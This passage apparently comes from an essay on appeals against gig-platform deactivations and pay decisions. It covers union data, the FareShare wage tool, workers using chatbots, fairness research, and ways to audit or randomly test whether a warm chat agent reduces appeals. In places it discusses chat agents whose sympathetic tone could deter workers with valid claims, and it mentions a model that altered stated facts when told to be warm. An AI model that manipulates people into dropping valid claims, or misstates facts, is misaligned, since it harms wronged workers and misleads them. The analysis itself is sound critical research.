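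Both New York figures could therefore be roughly right. Suppose 1,000 drivers lose access, 800 over paperwork and 200 over rider complaints. All 800 return after updating their documents, and 10 of the other 200 win their appeals. An organisation that handles every case would report a success rate of 81%, while a survey of only the drivers accused by riders would find 5%. Most of the successes are recourse in the earlier sense, and nearly all the contested cases fail. These numbers are invented, and neither organisation has published the breakdown needed to test this explanation.

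The Seattle figure comes from *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023), which draws on about 1,400 cases, a survey and focus groups. Yoon-Hendricks (2023), in *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*, reports that over half of the deactivations were for minor issues, such as an expired licence, a scan sent instead of an original document, or a false finding in an automated background check. About 44% involved safety, including passenger complaints.

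So an 80% success rate doesn't mean 80% of the decisions were wrong. An expired licence is a correct reason to stop someone driving, but a false background check is an error. Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report* describes a common case in between, where an accident that wasn't the driver's fault still appears on their driving record. The drivers also had union representatives and could go to arbitration under a city law. Lyft objected that the study left out other ways to request a review. Uber said humans control its evaluation process.

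In these cases, the median suspension lasted 111 days among drivers who got their accounts back. Drivers Union's *UW study* (2023) reports that 80% of surveyed drivers could reach a helpful representative at the union's centre, but only 23% of those drivers strongly agreed that they could resolve an unjust deactivation with Uber and Lyft.

The Action Center on Race and the Economy, which helped launch a campaign against deactivations, surveyed 727 drivers, all of them deactivated in the previous five years. A sample chosen this way can't show how often companies deactivate drivers wrongly or how an average appeal turns out. Uber repeated to Walk-Morris its promise that people review every appeal.

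Human review doesn't guarantee a correct result. ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026) describes drivers who got their accounts back only after the television station sent their documents to Uber. Uber had flagged Moises Butron's new driving licence as fraudulent. The new licence lacked the middle initial on his old one because his birth certificate doesn't include it. Another driver, Joe Covington, had been trying to return since 2022.

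Uber told the station that detection systems may flag drivers first, but that a human reviewer had made the errors in these cases and no driver loses access without human review. In 2024, another Uber spokesperson had told Capital & Main that the company deactivates some accounts automatically, for example when documents are about to expire. The policy may have changed, or Uber may no longer call that a deactivation. Until the station stepped in, anyone counting failed appeals as correct decisions would have included these errors.

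Some errors come to light without an appeal. New York City found that Uber Eats had used automated rules to deactivate couriers for cancelled orders even when they weren't at fault, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Mamdani secures a multimillion dollar settlement over delivery worker wage theft*. Uber agreed to reinstate up to 10,000 of them, which the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection called a first for the city. The company doesn't publish the threshold that triggers the rule, so an individual courier could hardly have shown that it was unfair.

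### Working out what a lost account cost

A driver who proves that a deactivation was wrong may be owed lost wages, but someone has to calculate them. Drivers Union used to do this by hand. A representative took screenshots of 12 weeks of earnings on the driver's phone, and a paralegal or lawyer copied the figures into a spreadsheet. Some drivers couldn't show their earnings because they were locked out of the app.

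Researchers at Princeton and other universities built FareShare to replace this process. During the intake interview, the driver agrees to share data with the union and signs in to Uber or Lyft through the tool. The data company Argyle then copies the trip records, which takes up to 24 hours. A union lawyer enters the deactivation date, and the software multiplies the driver's average daily earnings over the previous 84 days by the number of days lost. It then adds interest, at 12% by default.

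A driver who made $8,400 in those 84 days averaged $100 a day, so a 111-day suspension would cost $11,100 before interest. Seattle's rules also set a fixed rate of $200 a day for cases where the company neither supplies earnings records nor accepts the driver's. That rate would double this claim to $22,200, which gives the company good reason to produce the records.

The researchers tested FareShare with the union for three months from the end of December 2024. It cut the time for collecting earnings from about 25 minutes to 2.5, and the time for writing a report from two or three hours to about two minutes. Lawyers also found other uses for the data, in one case using the recorded coordinates to confirm a disputed trip that the company had left out.

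However, the tool often failed. Of the 178 accounts drivers linked, 35 never transferred their data, mostly on Uber because of errors at Argyle. Uber's security system sometimes emailed drivers in Seattle a warning that someone had signed in from Chicago, which frightened people already in trouble over their accounts. Representatives kept taking screenshots as a backup, and lawyers gave up on the tool in some cases. Only two lawyers rated its usability, and three months is too short to show whether the union will keep using it.

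FareShare calculates what a wrongful deactivation cost the driver, but people still have to argue that the deactivation was wrongful. By the time the researchers wrote, the union reported more than 1,400 drivers reactivated and about $3.5 million recovered, most of it before the tool existed. Trained representatives, who often spoke the driver's language, and the right to arbitration probably contributed more to these results than any software.

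### Workers who bring their own chatbot

Drivers without such a union have started using general chatbots instead. Tech Times UK's *Gig Workers Turn to ChatGPT to Fight Uber and Instacart Account Deactivations* (2026) summarises interviews by Business Insider, including one with an Uber driver in Tennessee who lost his account without a clear explanation. After consulting chatbots, he wrote a letter that cited his contract and asked for arbitration. One chatbot suggested sending it to Uber's chief executive as well as the usual address. About a week later, he could log in again.

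"I followed AI, and I guess it worked," he said. The letter may have led Uber to restore the account, or Uber may have been about to do so anyway. Uber said it evaluates claims on "data and facts", however the driver submits them.

A shopper for Instacart, a grocery delivery company, used ChatGPT to contest a claim that he had taken the wrong route. It helped him prepare evidence and estimate his lost wages, and advised him on when to reply. His case was still open when he spoke to Business Insider. Instacart said it doesn't take deactivations lightly.

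Robert Bruno, a professor of labour relations at the University of Illinois, thought that AI could help workers who can't afford a good lawyer. But he warned that an argument has to suit the arbitrator who hears it, and doubted that anyone could "just spit that out of Copilot or Claude". Legal documents written by AI can also contain errors that damage a worker's credibility. For example, a driver who cites a clause that isn't in the contract may lose a case they would have won by simply describing what happened.

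Chatbots may help most with small claims. If a chatbot cuts the time for the $4 appeal from 20 minutes to 3, those 3 minutes are worth $1, and the courier needs only a 25% chance of winning to break even. A chatbot can also write in fluent English for a worker who doesn't, and might point out a shortfall the worker had missed. Companies would receive more appeals, including more bad ones, and might use more software to answer them.

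A worker's chatbot can still use only the information the worker can give it. FareShare was valuable to lawyers because it held trip records they could check against the company's. ChatGPT could have written Bernard Moses a persuasive letter in seconds, but the letter would still have had to answer a complaint that a customer felt uncomfortable on an unidentified trip.

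## Whether warm delivery reduces appeals

Small sums, fear and missing information all keep workers from appealing. Feelings may matter too. If people mostly fight decisions when they feel insulted, a company could cut its appeals by being nice, without correcting a single mistake. For chat agents, that worry depends on five claims:

1. People contest decisions largely because they feel badly treated.
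2. Respectful, well-explained treatment makes people react less strongly to a bad outcome.
3. A chat agent can have the same effect.
4. Workers who react less strongly appeal less.
5. Some of the appeals they don't make would have succeeded.

The argument needs all five. For example, a kind agent might calm a driver who then appeals anyway because the rent is due.

Psychologists use the term "interactional fairness" for how fairly people feel someone treated and informed them. A driver could think £11 is a poor fare and accept that one formula sets everyone's fares, but still resent a curt reply from support, and only the complaint about the reply concerns interactional fairness.

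### Why dismissed workers make claims

The best-known evidence that treatment affects claims is *The Winding Road from Employee to Complainant* (Lind, Greenberg, Scott and Welchans, 2000), a study based on interviews with 996 workers who had recently been dismissed or laid off. The interviewers asked how the employer had handled the job loss and whether the worker had considered or made a wrongful termination claim. Claiming was most closely associated with how workers felt the employer had treated them when the job ended and how much they expected to win.

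So both treatment and money matter. But the study is a survey, and workers who have decided to sue may remember their dismissal as harsher than it was. Employers who dismiss people unlawfully may also be rude about it, in which case some of the claims resulted from the unlawful dismissal rather than the rudeness.

Unlike most people who sue a former employer, a driver who appeals a deactivation wants to go back to work, and so has a strong reason to appeal however courteous the notice was.

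Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) report in *An integrative framework* that a fair outcome does more than a fair process to make people satisfied with a result, while a fair process does more to improve their opinion of the institution. A courier who is politely refused a missing £8 might therefore think well of the platform but still want the money. That good opinion could even encourage an appeal, because the courier would expect a fair hearing.

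### A pay cut explained in two ways

The evidence that good treatment softens a bad outcome is stronger. The classic study, Greenberg's *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990), followed non-union workers at three factories in the American Midwest that made small parts, mostly for aircraft and cars. After losing two large contracts, the parent company cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of the plants instead of laying people off. Pay at the third stayed the same.

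At one of the two plants, the company president met the staff for about 90 minutes. The president showed charts of the company's cash flow, promised that everyone would take the same cut, and spent an hour answering questions, expressing regret each time. The president told them, "I think of you all as family." At the other plant, a vice president spoke for about 15 minutes, mentioned the lost contracts, and took one or two questions before leaving to catch a plane.

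Greenberg measured theft as the share of stock missing each week after allowing for waste, sales, normal use and depreciation. During the pay cut, losses averaged 8.9% at the plant with the short meeting, 5.7% at the plant with the long meeting and 3.7% at the plant where pay hadn't changed. Losses didn't differ significantly among the three plants before the cut or after it ended. If the plant with unchanged pay is a fair baseline, the long meeting prevented about three-fifths of the extra theft.

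Twelve of the 52 people still at the plant with the short meeting resigned during the pay cut, compared with one person at the other two plants combined. Workers who had attended the long meeting rated their pay about as fair as before, while the average rating at the plant with the short meeting fell from 57 to 40 on a scale from 20 to 90.

The president expressed more regret and gave more information than the other speaker, so Greenberg couldn't separate the effects of regret and information. The president was also more senior and stayed longer. In terms of the four versions of the Leeds driver's notice, Greenberg compared something like the warm notice with reasons to a fairly cold one with few reasons. Critics worry about the warm notice without reasons, which no plant received.

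The workers at the first plant also had no error to correct. The company had lost its contracts, the cut was temporary, and it was reasonable to feel calmer after seeing the charts. Greenberg warns that an explanation works only if people see it as honest and not manipulative. That depends on what they believe, so false charts might have kept theft down just as well for ten weeks.

Brockner, Wiesenfeld and Diekmann argue in *Towards a "Fairer" Conception of Process Fairness* that a very fair process can stop people from feeling good about themselves or in control. A driver who loses after a careful hearing can't as easily blame a careless company for the result, and may take it harder.

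### Bad news from a machine

Greenberg's president could take the same pay cut as the staff. A chat agent can't, but it may have a different advantage. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, found that customers respond better to a disappointing offer from an AI agent than from a person. In one of their examples, an Uber passenger is offered a return price three times the outward one. Passengers in that position would be more likely to buy, more satisfied and more willing to use Uber again if an AI made the offer.

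Garvey and colleagues explain this by the intentions people attribute to whoever makes the offer. People don't usually think a machine is greedy, so they have less reason to punish it for a bad offer. They don't think it is generous either, so they respond better to a better-than-expected offer when it comes from a human. The researchers advise companies to use AI for news such as cancellations, rejections and negative evaluations. They also describe a "blind spot" in consumers and ask whether it is ethical to use AI to get around people's resistance to poor offers.

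The customers in these studies were deciding whether to accept something new. A courier whose pay is short has already done the work and may be less willing to excuse the machine.

Research on employment has found a similar pattern. Tomprou and Lee (2021), in *Employment relationships in algorithmic management*, ran five online experiments on the promises people believe an employer has made to them. In the last experiment, an employer failed to deliver two of the three things it had promised. Participants were more inclined to quit when the agent responsible was a human than when it was an algorithm.

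People also saw a more serious breach when a human agent, rather than software, broke a promise of personal support or career development. For tangible promises such as salary, the type of agent didn't change how serious the breach seemed, but it still affected how much people wanted to leave. So people may recognise equally well that an employer has short-changed them, but be less inclined to act when software was responsible. Quitting is different from appealing, though, and someone who stays may have more reason to appeal.

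### The Minecraft factory

The study closest to a real workplace used a video game. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) built a "factory" on a private server for Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. They recruited 382 existing players so that the workers would have a realistic idea of their own ability. Each worker tried to make an iron pickaxe in each of three ten-minute rounds.

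After every round, a manager rated the worker as a beginner, which paid nothing, an intermediate player, which paid 20 cents, or an advanced player, which paid 50 cents. Workers then rated the fairness of the evaluation and, at each round, reported their motivation. In the game, workers saw an avatar with a label identifying the manager as a human player or an AI program.

The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of four kinds of manager. Human managers were participants who had done best in a training session. A rule-based AI judged workers by how quickly they moved through the steps towards the pickaxe. A second AI was trained on paid reviewers' ratings of gameplay videos. In the fourth group, a human manager decided after seeing the rule-based AI's recommendation.

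| Manager | Workers | Average pay per round | Share rated advanced | Felt fairness, compared with a human manager | Motivation, compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 94 | 29 cents | 46% | – | – |
| Human advised by the rule-based AI | 95 | 26 cents | 31% | Lower, but not significantly | No clear difference |
| Rule-based AI | 98 | 18 cents | 1% | No difference | No clear difference |
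| AI trained on reviewers' ratings | 95 | 11 cents | 1% | Lower | Lower |

The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than the human managers, but its workers didn't feel less fairly treated overall. Low skill alone doesn't explain the lower pay. Before starting, the workers as a whole had rated their own skill, and pay based on those ratings would have been about 28 cents a round.

Under human managers, workers' sense of fairness depended heavily on whether the rating matched their self-assessment. Under the rule-based AI, the gap in perceived fairness between workers who got the rating they expected and those who got a lower one was less than half as large. Workers were also less pleased when the AI rated them above their self-assessment than when a human manager did, which fits Garvey and colleagues' finding that people give machines less credit for good news.

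Dong and colleagues think people take less offence at a machine's decisions because they don't read disrespect into them. The group with AI-advised human managers supports this. When a person delivered a rating that AI had influenced, workers' sense of fairness again followed how closely the rating matched their expectations.

Workers would accept only so much. When the harsher AI paid 11 cents a round, perceived fairness and motivation both fell. The cause may be the size of the cut or how that AI judged people, since the two AIs differed in both respects.

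The researchers call the result "silent exploitation", but the silence was partly due to the experiment's design. They switched off the chat between human managers and workers to make the human and AI conditions comparable. Workers couldn't talk to each other, and the procedure included no appeals. The rule-based AI used no apologies, sympathy or friendly wording, so the workers' muted reaction to it was not an effect of warmth.

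The stakes were low too. Over three rounds, a worker earned about 33 cents less under the rule-based AI than under a human manager, in addition to a fixed $7.80 for taking part. The workers were mostly young men, and the job lasted 40 minutes. A courier who loses 40% of a week's income would surely notice more. Still, this is the only one of these studies in which a working program cut actual pay, and the workers took it more calmly than they would have from a person.

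### Would warmth strengthen the effect or undo it?

If people forgive a machine because it seems impersonal, making it seem like a person could remove the advantage. Garvey and colleagues found that people see stronger intentions behind an AI with humanlike features. This helps when the news is good, because the machine seems generous, but it could seem greedy when the news is bad. The American Marketing Association's *Strategies for Leveraging AI in the Customer Experience* concludes that humanising an AI can make customers suspicious when it delivers unexpectedly bad news or is in an adversarial exchange.

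A message that begins "I'm so sorry, I know how hard this is" suggests a sender with feelings and intentions, so the worker may ask why someone who understands so well won't change the decision. On this view, the third claim in the argument combines two opposing effects, and the evidence that people react less strongly to machines is about machines that don't express warmth.

A field experiment with a chatbot suggests that both effects can occur at once. Schanke, Burtch and Ray (2020), in *Estimating the Impact of 'Humanizing' Customer Service Chatbots*, worked with an American shop that buys used clothes through Facebook Messenger. The chatbot asked customers what they had, made a cash offer and, if they accepted, produced a shipping label. For each of 323 customers, the researchers randomly switched three humanlike features on or off: a human name with casual language and typing signals,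 a delay that imitated typing, and a joke before the offer. They also varied the offer around the shop's usual $3.50 per item.

About 2.6% of customers completed the deal with a chatbot that had none of these features, compared with an estimate of about 13% for a chatbot with all three. But customers of the most humanlike chatbot were also much more sensitive to the amount offered. The researchers estimated that its advantage would have vanished if the offer had been roughly 50 cents below the usual price.

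Only 27 customers completed a sale in this experiment, so the figures could easily be wrong. A second experiment, with 546 customers, tested the name and casual style alone. These raised the completion rate by about 5 percentage points, which confirms that humanlike features can increase sales, but the experiment didn't retest sensitivity to the offer. Schanke and colleagues suggest that customers begin to judge fairness or negotiate when a chatbot seems more human. A courier might likewise accept a friendly agent's explanation of a full payment but haggle over a payment of £4 out of £8.

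Angry people may react worst to a humanlike agent. Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, in *Blame the Bot*, asked 201 people to imagine that a new camera had arrived broken before a trip. In the version designed to make them angry, the delivery had also been late, and staff had put them on hold and passed them around. Participants then used either an "Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie", which had a face and wrote as "I". Among the angry participants, satisfaction was 2.09 out of 5 with Jamie and 2.58 with the plain version. Those in a neutral mood were slightly more satisfied with Jamie, but the difference wasn't significant.

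Further experiments showed why. People expected more of Jamie than of the plain version before the chat, but rated the two about equally helpful afterwards. They were therefore more disappointed with Jamie, and this made angry people less willing to buy from the company. The humanlike features did no harm when the chatbot answered the question fully. Telling people beforehand not to expect too much removed the extra expectations.

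The researchers also analysed 461,689 real chats with a telephone company's chatbot. Angry customers gave the chatbot lower ratings the more often they used its name. The company hadn't varied the chatbot, and only about 7.5% of chats had a rating, so the experiments are stronger evidence of cause. In both the chats and the experiments, "humanlike" meant a name, a face and a conversational style, not sympathy with the customer's loss.

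Sad participants had the opposite reaction from angry ones. When Crolic and colleagues ran the camera experiment with sadness in place of anger, Jamie scored 2.53 and the plain version 1.90. Drivers who lose an account may be furious, miserable or both. A friendly agent might irritate those who were going to appeal anyway and comfort those who were already close to giving up. If so, warmth would do the most harm to the workers least likely to appeal. This is a guess, because the study measured satisfaction and buying, not appeals.

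Some people also find any automated manager disrespectful. The Darden School of Business describes an experiment by Roshni Raveendhran and colleagues in which an algorithm told participants to think of names for a coffee shop and then scored their ideas. The researchers told some participants that their manager was an AI and others that it was a person. Although the process was identical, those told it was an AI felt they were treated with less politeness, dignity and respect, and they trusted the organisation less. Both groups were positive about the experience overall.

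This seems to contradict the Minecraft result, but the two studies covered different things. Dong and colleagues asked whether the evaluation was consistent and whether workers deserved the result, but not about respect or dignity. A worker can find a machine's rating fair and still feel demeaned by having a machine as a boss. If feeling demeaned drives people to contest decisions, as the study of dismissed workers suggests, automated management could produce more appeals. A warm tone might then reduce appeals towards the number a human manager would get.

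### Apologies without a remedy

Uber has tested apologies, though on passengers rather than drivers. In *Toward An Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with 1.5 million riders who had experienced late trips. The best apology came with a coupon for a future trip. Some apologies were worse than sending nothing, particularly for riders who received them repeatedly.

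Workers are likely to get repeated apologies if a chat agent opens every refusal with one. By the third message about the same £8 dispute, the apology may mainly remind the courier that nothing has changed. An empty apology could also annoy drivers more than passengers, because drivers may have lost income where passengers lost some time, and drivers may find it harder to switch to another company.

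Halperin and colleagues' result also separates the wording of an apology from any compensation that comes with it, such as a coupon. If the courier accepts £4 and drops the claim for the rest, the money may have persuaded them rather than the friendly wording. To attribute the lost claim to warmth, one would have to know whether the courier would also have dropped it after a blunt offer of £4.

### A friendly channel may bring in more complaints

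To appeal, a worker has to feel wronged enough and also get through the process. A chat agent can make the process much easier, for example by turning a rambling message into a claim with a date and an amount. Lyft reports that customers open up to its assistant, which suggests that some people will mention problems they would never have put in a form. Schanke and colleagues also found signs that customers gave personal details more readily to a humanlike chatbot, though this part of their evidence wasn't experimental.

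Suppose 1,000 couriers are each missing £8. With a cold message and a web form, 300 are annoyed enough to act, and 100 finish the form. With a warm agent that writes the claim for them, only 200 are annoyed enough to act, but 150 submit a claim. Although a third fewer couriers want to complain, the company receives 50% more claims.

Now suppose the same agent is equally warm but can't file a claim. Of the 200 annoyed couriers, perhaps 40 find the form themselves, so the number of claims falls from 150 to 40 with no change in tone. These numbers are invented, but they show why we can't settle the fourth claim, that calmer workers appeal less, by looking at tone alone. Whether the agent offers a way to appeal may matter far more than how kindly it writes.

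Companies' own experience is also hard to interpret, because a platform that replaces a form with a friendly agent changes the tone, effort, speed and often the information all at once. Even if appeals then rise, the warm tone might have discouraged some workers from appealing.

### No direct test

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied the tone of messages to workers, whether from a platform or from a chat agent in an ordinary workplace, and counted the appeals that followed. Research on tone in customer service has mostly measured how customers feel. *Touch Your Heart* (2018), a paper on a chatbot that adjusts its tone, lists earlier findings that an apologetic tone raised customers' satisfaction and that an empathetic tone increased trust and reduced stress. Those findings don't show whether customers dropped their complaints.

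A happier customer might drop a complaint, but one who trusts the company more may be more willing to explain what went wrong, and one under less stress may write a better appeal. Satisfaction can also rise because the agent solved the problem, which leaves nothing to appeal.

The argument therefore depends on combining findings from different settings. Dismissed workers who feel mistreated are more likely to file claims, a caring and detailed explanation reduced theft, and people react less to bad news from a machine. Each finding is reasonably sound on its own. The weakest step is assuming that warmth works when it comes from a machine, because research suggests it could help, do nothing or backfire, depending on the worker's mood and whether the problem gets solved.

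### Whose appeals would disappear

If warm delivery reduces appeals, there is no reason to expect it to deter only hopeless ones, whose loss would do no harm. The sympathetic wording is the same whether or not the company has made a mistake, so it can't help a worker judge the strength of the case.

Suppose 100 drivers lose their accounts, 20 of them by mistake, and half of each group would normally appeal. That makes 10 good appeals and 40 bad ones. If vague sympathy discouraged one in five appeals of each kind, two wrongly deactivated drivers would permanently lose accounts that a correct review would have restored. Reviewers would also have eight fewer bad appeals to handle, which is a real benefit to the company.

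Unlike warmth alone, specific reasons show a driver whether there is anything to contest. The president in Greenberg's study gave people reasons they could use, so the study is not evidence that any soothing message will work.

Platforms sometimes block accounts by mistake, as the cases in Texas and New York showed. If a warm manner deters many workers from appealing, regardless of the merits of their cases, some of the lost appeals would almost certainly have succeeded. The fifth claim is the safest in the argument, as long as the fourth is true.

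The Minecraft experiment can't show how many. Players had no official skill level to check the ratings against, so the rule-based AI's lower ratings might have been too harsh or the human managers' ratings too generous. Workers' own opinions fell between the two and only slightly favour the explanation that the AI was too harsh.

### Pay, schedules and blocked accounts

Warm delivery could plausibly reduce appeals over pay, but tone is probably not the main cause. The best evidence shows people accepting lower pay from a blunt program, so a platform that sets fares by software may already face a weaker reaction, even without a warm chat agent. Warm wording could reduce appeals a little further when the sum is small, but few couriers pursue small sums anyway. An agent that can file the claim would probably increase the number of appeals.

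A friendly manner is unlikely to make a driver overlook a larger underpayment, such as a missing £200. People in the Minecraft factory stopped accepting the AI's decisions when pay fell far enough or the judgements seemed wrong enough, and the clothing customers cared more about the amount when the chatbot seemed human. A believable but wrong explanation, whatever its tone, might lead a driver to overlook the missing money.

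The evidence is too thin to show whether warm delivery reduces appeals over scheduling. Tomprou and Lee cite earlier research in which people found algorithms and human managers equally fair and trustworthy at assigning shifts and tasks. Schanke and colleagues cite a contrary prediction, that employees would resent shifts set by an algorithm because they had less say in them. Neither the finding nor the prediction concerns tone. Employees usually take complaints about shifts to a supervisor, and a warm agent could reduce those conversations if employees took their questions to it instead. It would then matter whether the agent passed on requests for more hours or only explained how the roster works. Employers can limit the harm by keeping a supervisor available.

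For deactivation, warmth probably prevents few initial appeals. With their income at stake, most drivers will appeal anyway, as nearly all those in the New York survey did. Many will also be angry, and humanlike chatbots did worst with angry customers. Tone may have more influence later, when a driver whose appeal has failed decides whether to go to arbitration, a union or a television station. That decision is closer to the one the dismissed workers faced, and how those workers felt their employer had treated them was closely associated with whether they made a claim.

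Warm delivery probably has a smaller effect on deactivation appeals than on small pay claims. But drivers who are on a short suspension, have other income or are in low spirits may still accept a gentle message and wait instead of appealing. Each of them could lose far more than a worker who misses a pay claim, because a wrong deactivation can last for months.

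## What a fall in appeals shows and how to test it

Suppose a platform rewrites its deactivation notices and appeals fall by a fifth. The fall alone doesn't show whether workers now understand the platform's decisions better, as the company might conclude, or were put off appealing by the new notices, as a union might conclude.

### One fall, several causes

A hypothetical platform deactivates 10,000 workers in a year, 1,000 of them by mistake. When a wrongly deactivated worker appeals, reviewers correct the mistake 80% of the time. In this simplified example, they never reinstate anyone the platform was right to remove.

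With a plain notice, 500 of the wrongly deactivated workers and 900 of the 9,000 others appeal. Reviewers reinstate 400 of these 1,400 workers, so the overturn rate (the share of appealed decisions that the company reverses) is 28.6%. The platform then changes its notice, and the table compares the plain notice with three possible results of the change.

| Case | Appeals (wrongly + rightly deactivated) | Reinstated | Overturn rate | Unappealed errors | Error share among unappealed decisions |
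|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain notice | 500 + 900 = 1,400 | 400 | 28.6% | 500 | 5.8% |
| Even discouragement | 400 + 720 = 1,120 | 320 | 28.6% | 600 | 6.8% |
| Better reasons | 500 + 450 = 950 | 400 | 42.1% | 500 | 5.5% |
| Discouragement of the wronged | 300 + 820 = 1,120 | 240 | 21.4% | 700 | 7.9% |

Under even discouragement, the new wording deters one in five workers from appealing, whether or not they have a good case. The overturn rate stays at 28.6%, so a manager watching only that figure would see no problem, although 80 fewer people get their accounts back.

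Giving workers better reasons produces the largest fall in appeals and harms nobody. Workers who shared an account see the login record and don't appeal, while wrongly deactivated workers appeal as often as before. The overturn rate therefore rises to 42.1%, which a newspaper could report as a scandal.

The new notice might also mostly discourage people with good cases, for example because they trust the company to fix its own mistake. In that case, appeals fall to 1,120, the same number as if the notice discouraged everyone equally, but the overturn rate drops to 21.4%. The company could present this as proof that its decisions have become more accurate.

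The overturn rate alone may not separate these cases, because it also depends on the reviewers and the software. Suppose discouragement were even, but overworked reviewers caught only 60% of mistakes. They would reinstate 240 of 1,120 people, the same figures as for discouragement of the wronged. Or suppose the software improved, so that only 800 deactivations were wrong. If half of those workers appealed, along with 720 others, the company would report 320 reinstatements from 1,120 appeals. These figures match those for even discouragement, although no worker with a good case was put off.

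Telling these cases apart requires checking a random sample of the unappealed decisions. The error share among them would be 4.5% with the improved software and 6.8% under even discouragement. The number of errors matters as well as the share. Better reasons lower the share from 5.8% to 5.5%, but only by adding correct decisions to the unappealed group, so 500 errors still stand.

### Why a company might not look

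Fewer appeals save a company money, whatever the reason for the drop. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) models customer service departments in which the first agent can offer only limited compensation. A customer who wants more must take the claim to a manager, which takes time and is annoying. Economists call this a hassle cost. It screens out people with small claims and some with false ones. The model's main result is that a company can make more profit with this structure.

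Suppose an agent offers £4 to a courier who is owed £8, and the courier would give up £5 to avoid the time and annoyance of reaching a manager. The manager could add only £4, so the courier accepts. A courier owed £20 would turn down the same offer and go to the manager, since another £16 is at stake. The company saves £4 on the smaller claim without deciding that the claim was wrong.

*Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), which also includes interviews with call-centre managers, describes an Indian call centre that barred its first-level agents from giving refunds. The agents told callers who insisted on a refund to phone the American headquarters during office hours.

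Screening has a legitimate use, because requiring customers to bring in a broken laptop makes it harder to claim for a working one. Dukes (2016) found in *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* that screening is profitable only when hassle costs are high enough, and the University of Minnesota reports that companies that depend on keeping customers for years use it less. A courier in a town with one or two delivery apps is more like the customer of a company with few competitors. But the model covers customers, and it doesn't show that any platform set out to discourage its workers.

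A chat agent could become the first level of appeal. *Customer Service Operations* (2026) models a company that can have a chatbot, human staff or both handle cases before they reach an expert. In its examples with medium or high wages, the most profitable design has no human staff before the expert. If the chatbot has little authority to pay, a warm manner makes the first conversation more pleasant but doesn't make the next level easier to reach.

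Targets for resolution time reward the same result even if nobody planned it, since accepting £4 is quicker than reaching a manager. Speed can also be a misleading measure of service. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, covering 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. A randomly chosen group of workers supervised an AI agent that handled standard queries. Average chat time fell, but customers gave much lower ratings to the chats that the agent could handle.

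Wang and colleagues also found that the agent had little effect on how many customers came back about the same issue within seven days. Platforms should track repeat contacts too, but workers who give up don't write again, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that workers' problems were solved.

### Checking decisions that nobody appealed

American unemployment insurance already has such an audit. Every week, states draw random samples of denied claims, and investigators check whether each denial was correct. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025), each state must sample at least 150 denials a year for each of three types, including denials based on past wages and denials based on how the job ended. O'Rourke (2025) reports in *Workers Denied* that between 9% and 19% of denials over the past ten years were improper.

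Health insurance is another precedent. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), sampled denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Among refusals to approve treatment in advance, 13% were of requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. Among refusals to pay, 18% were of claims that met the rules, and most of those errors were mundane, such as an overlooked document or a system that staff hadn't updated.

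The unemployment audit also reports an adjusted rate, which leaves out mistakes that the state had already corrected or that an appeal had reversed. This is close to the rate of unappealed errors, but it also includes errors that were upheld on appeal. In a specimen report, the adjustment lowers the improper rate for wage denials only from 11.55% to 10.55%, so most of the mistakes had not been corrected or reversed when the audit ended.

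O'Rourke explains that this programme's investigators conduct new interviews and collect new data as well as reading the file. Platform auditors would also need to do this. An auditor who read only the Leeds driver's file would see two phones online under one account and agree with the software. A phone call would reveal the receipt for the new phone. Some cases will stay unclear, such as a passenger's word against a driver's months after the trip, and auditors should report those separately instead of counting them as correct.

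The programme also separately counts claims that a state was right to deny but denied for the wrong reason. Platforms should do the same, because a driver who is told the wrong reason will collect the wrong evidence.

The main weakness of small audits is imprecision. From 128 cases, the specimen report estimates the improper rate for wage denials at 11.55%, plus or minus 5.95 percentage points, so the true rate could be 6% or 17%. On the invented platform, auditors would need about 2,300 unappealed cases under each notice to reliably tell an error share of 5.8% from one of 7.9%. Telling 5.8% from 6.8% would take about 10,400 under each, more than the platform has in a year. An audit of a few hundred cases can show that many errors go unchallenged, but it can't show whether a change of tone added to them.

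### A randomised test of tone

An experiment can isolate the effect of tone. The platform would randomly send each newly deactivated worker either the cold or the warm version of the Leeds notice that gives reasons. Both would give the same facts, login record, deadline and link to request a review. Reviewers wouldn't know which version a worker had received. Both groups would contain about the same share of mistaken deactivations, so any large difference in appeals would come from the wording.

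A chat agent is harder to test because a model instructed to be warm may also change the facts it states, as Ibrahim and colleagues found. The platform could fix the text of the reason and the review option, let the agent vary only the sentences around them, and read a sample of transcripts to check that the fixed text was unchanged.

The invented platform gives a rough idea of how many workers the test needs. With the plain notice, 14% of workers appealed, and a fall of a fifth would bring that down to 11.2%. The standard formula for the number of workers in each group is:

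n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of workers in each group who appeal. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With p₁ = 0.14 and p₂ = 0.112, the calculation is 7.84 × (0.1204 + 0.0995) ÷ 0.000784, or about 2,200 workers per group.

Detecting a smaller effect would take far larger groups, with about 9,200 workers in each for a fall from 14% to 12.6%. Chicago's ride-hailing platforms together removed roughly 4,000 drivers a year, so even the 4,400-person test would take more than a year there.

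The test would show whether a warm tone reduces appeals, but the total number of appeals wouldn't show which workers had decided not to appeal. The platform could also compare reinstatements, which are more informative here than in ordinary company figures because the same software and reviewers handle both groups. If 3.2% of deactivated workers were reinstated in the warm-notice group and 4% in the other, the warm notice would have discouraged people with good cases. Detecting that difference would take about 8,500 workers per group.

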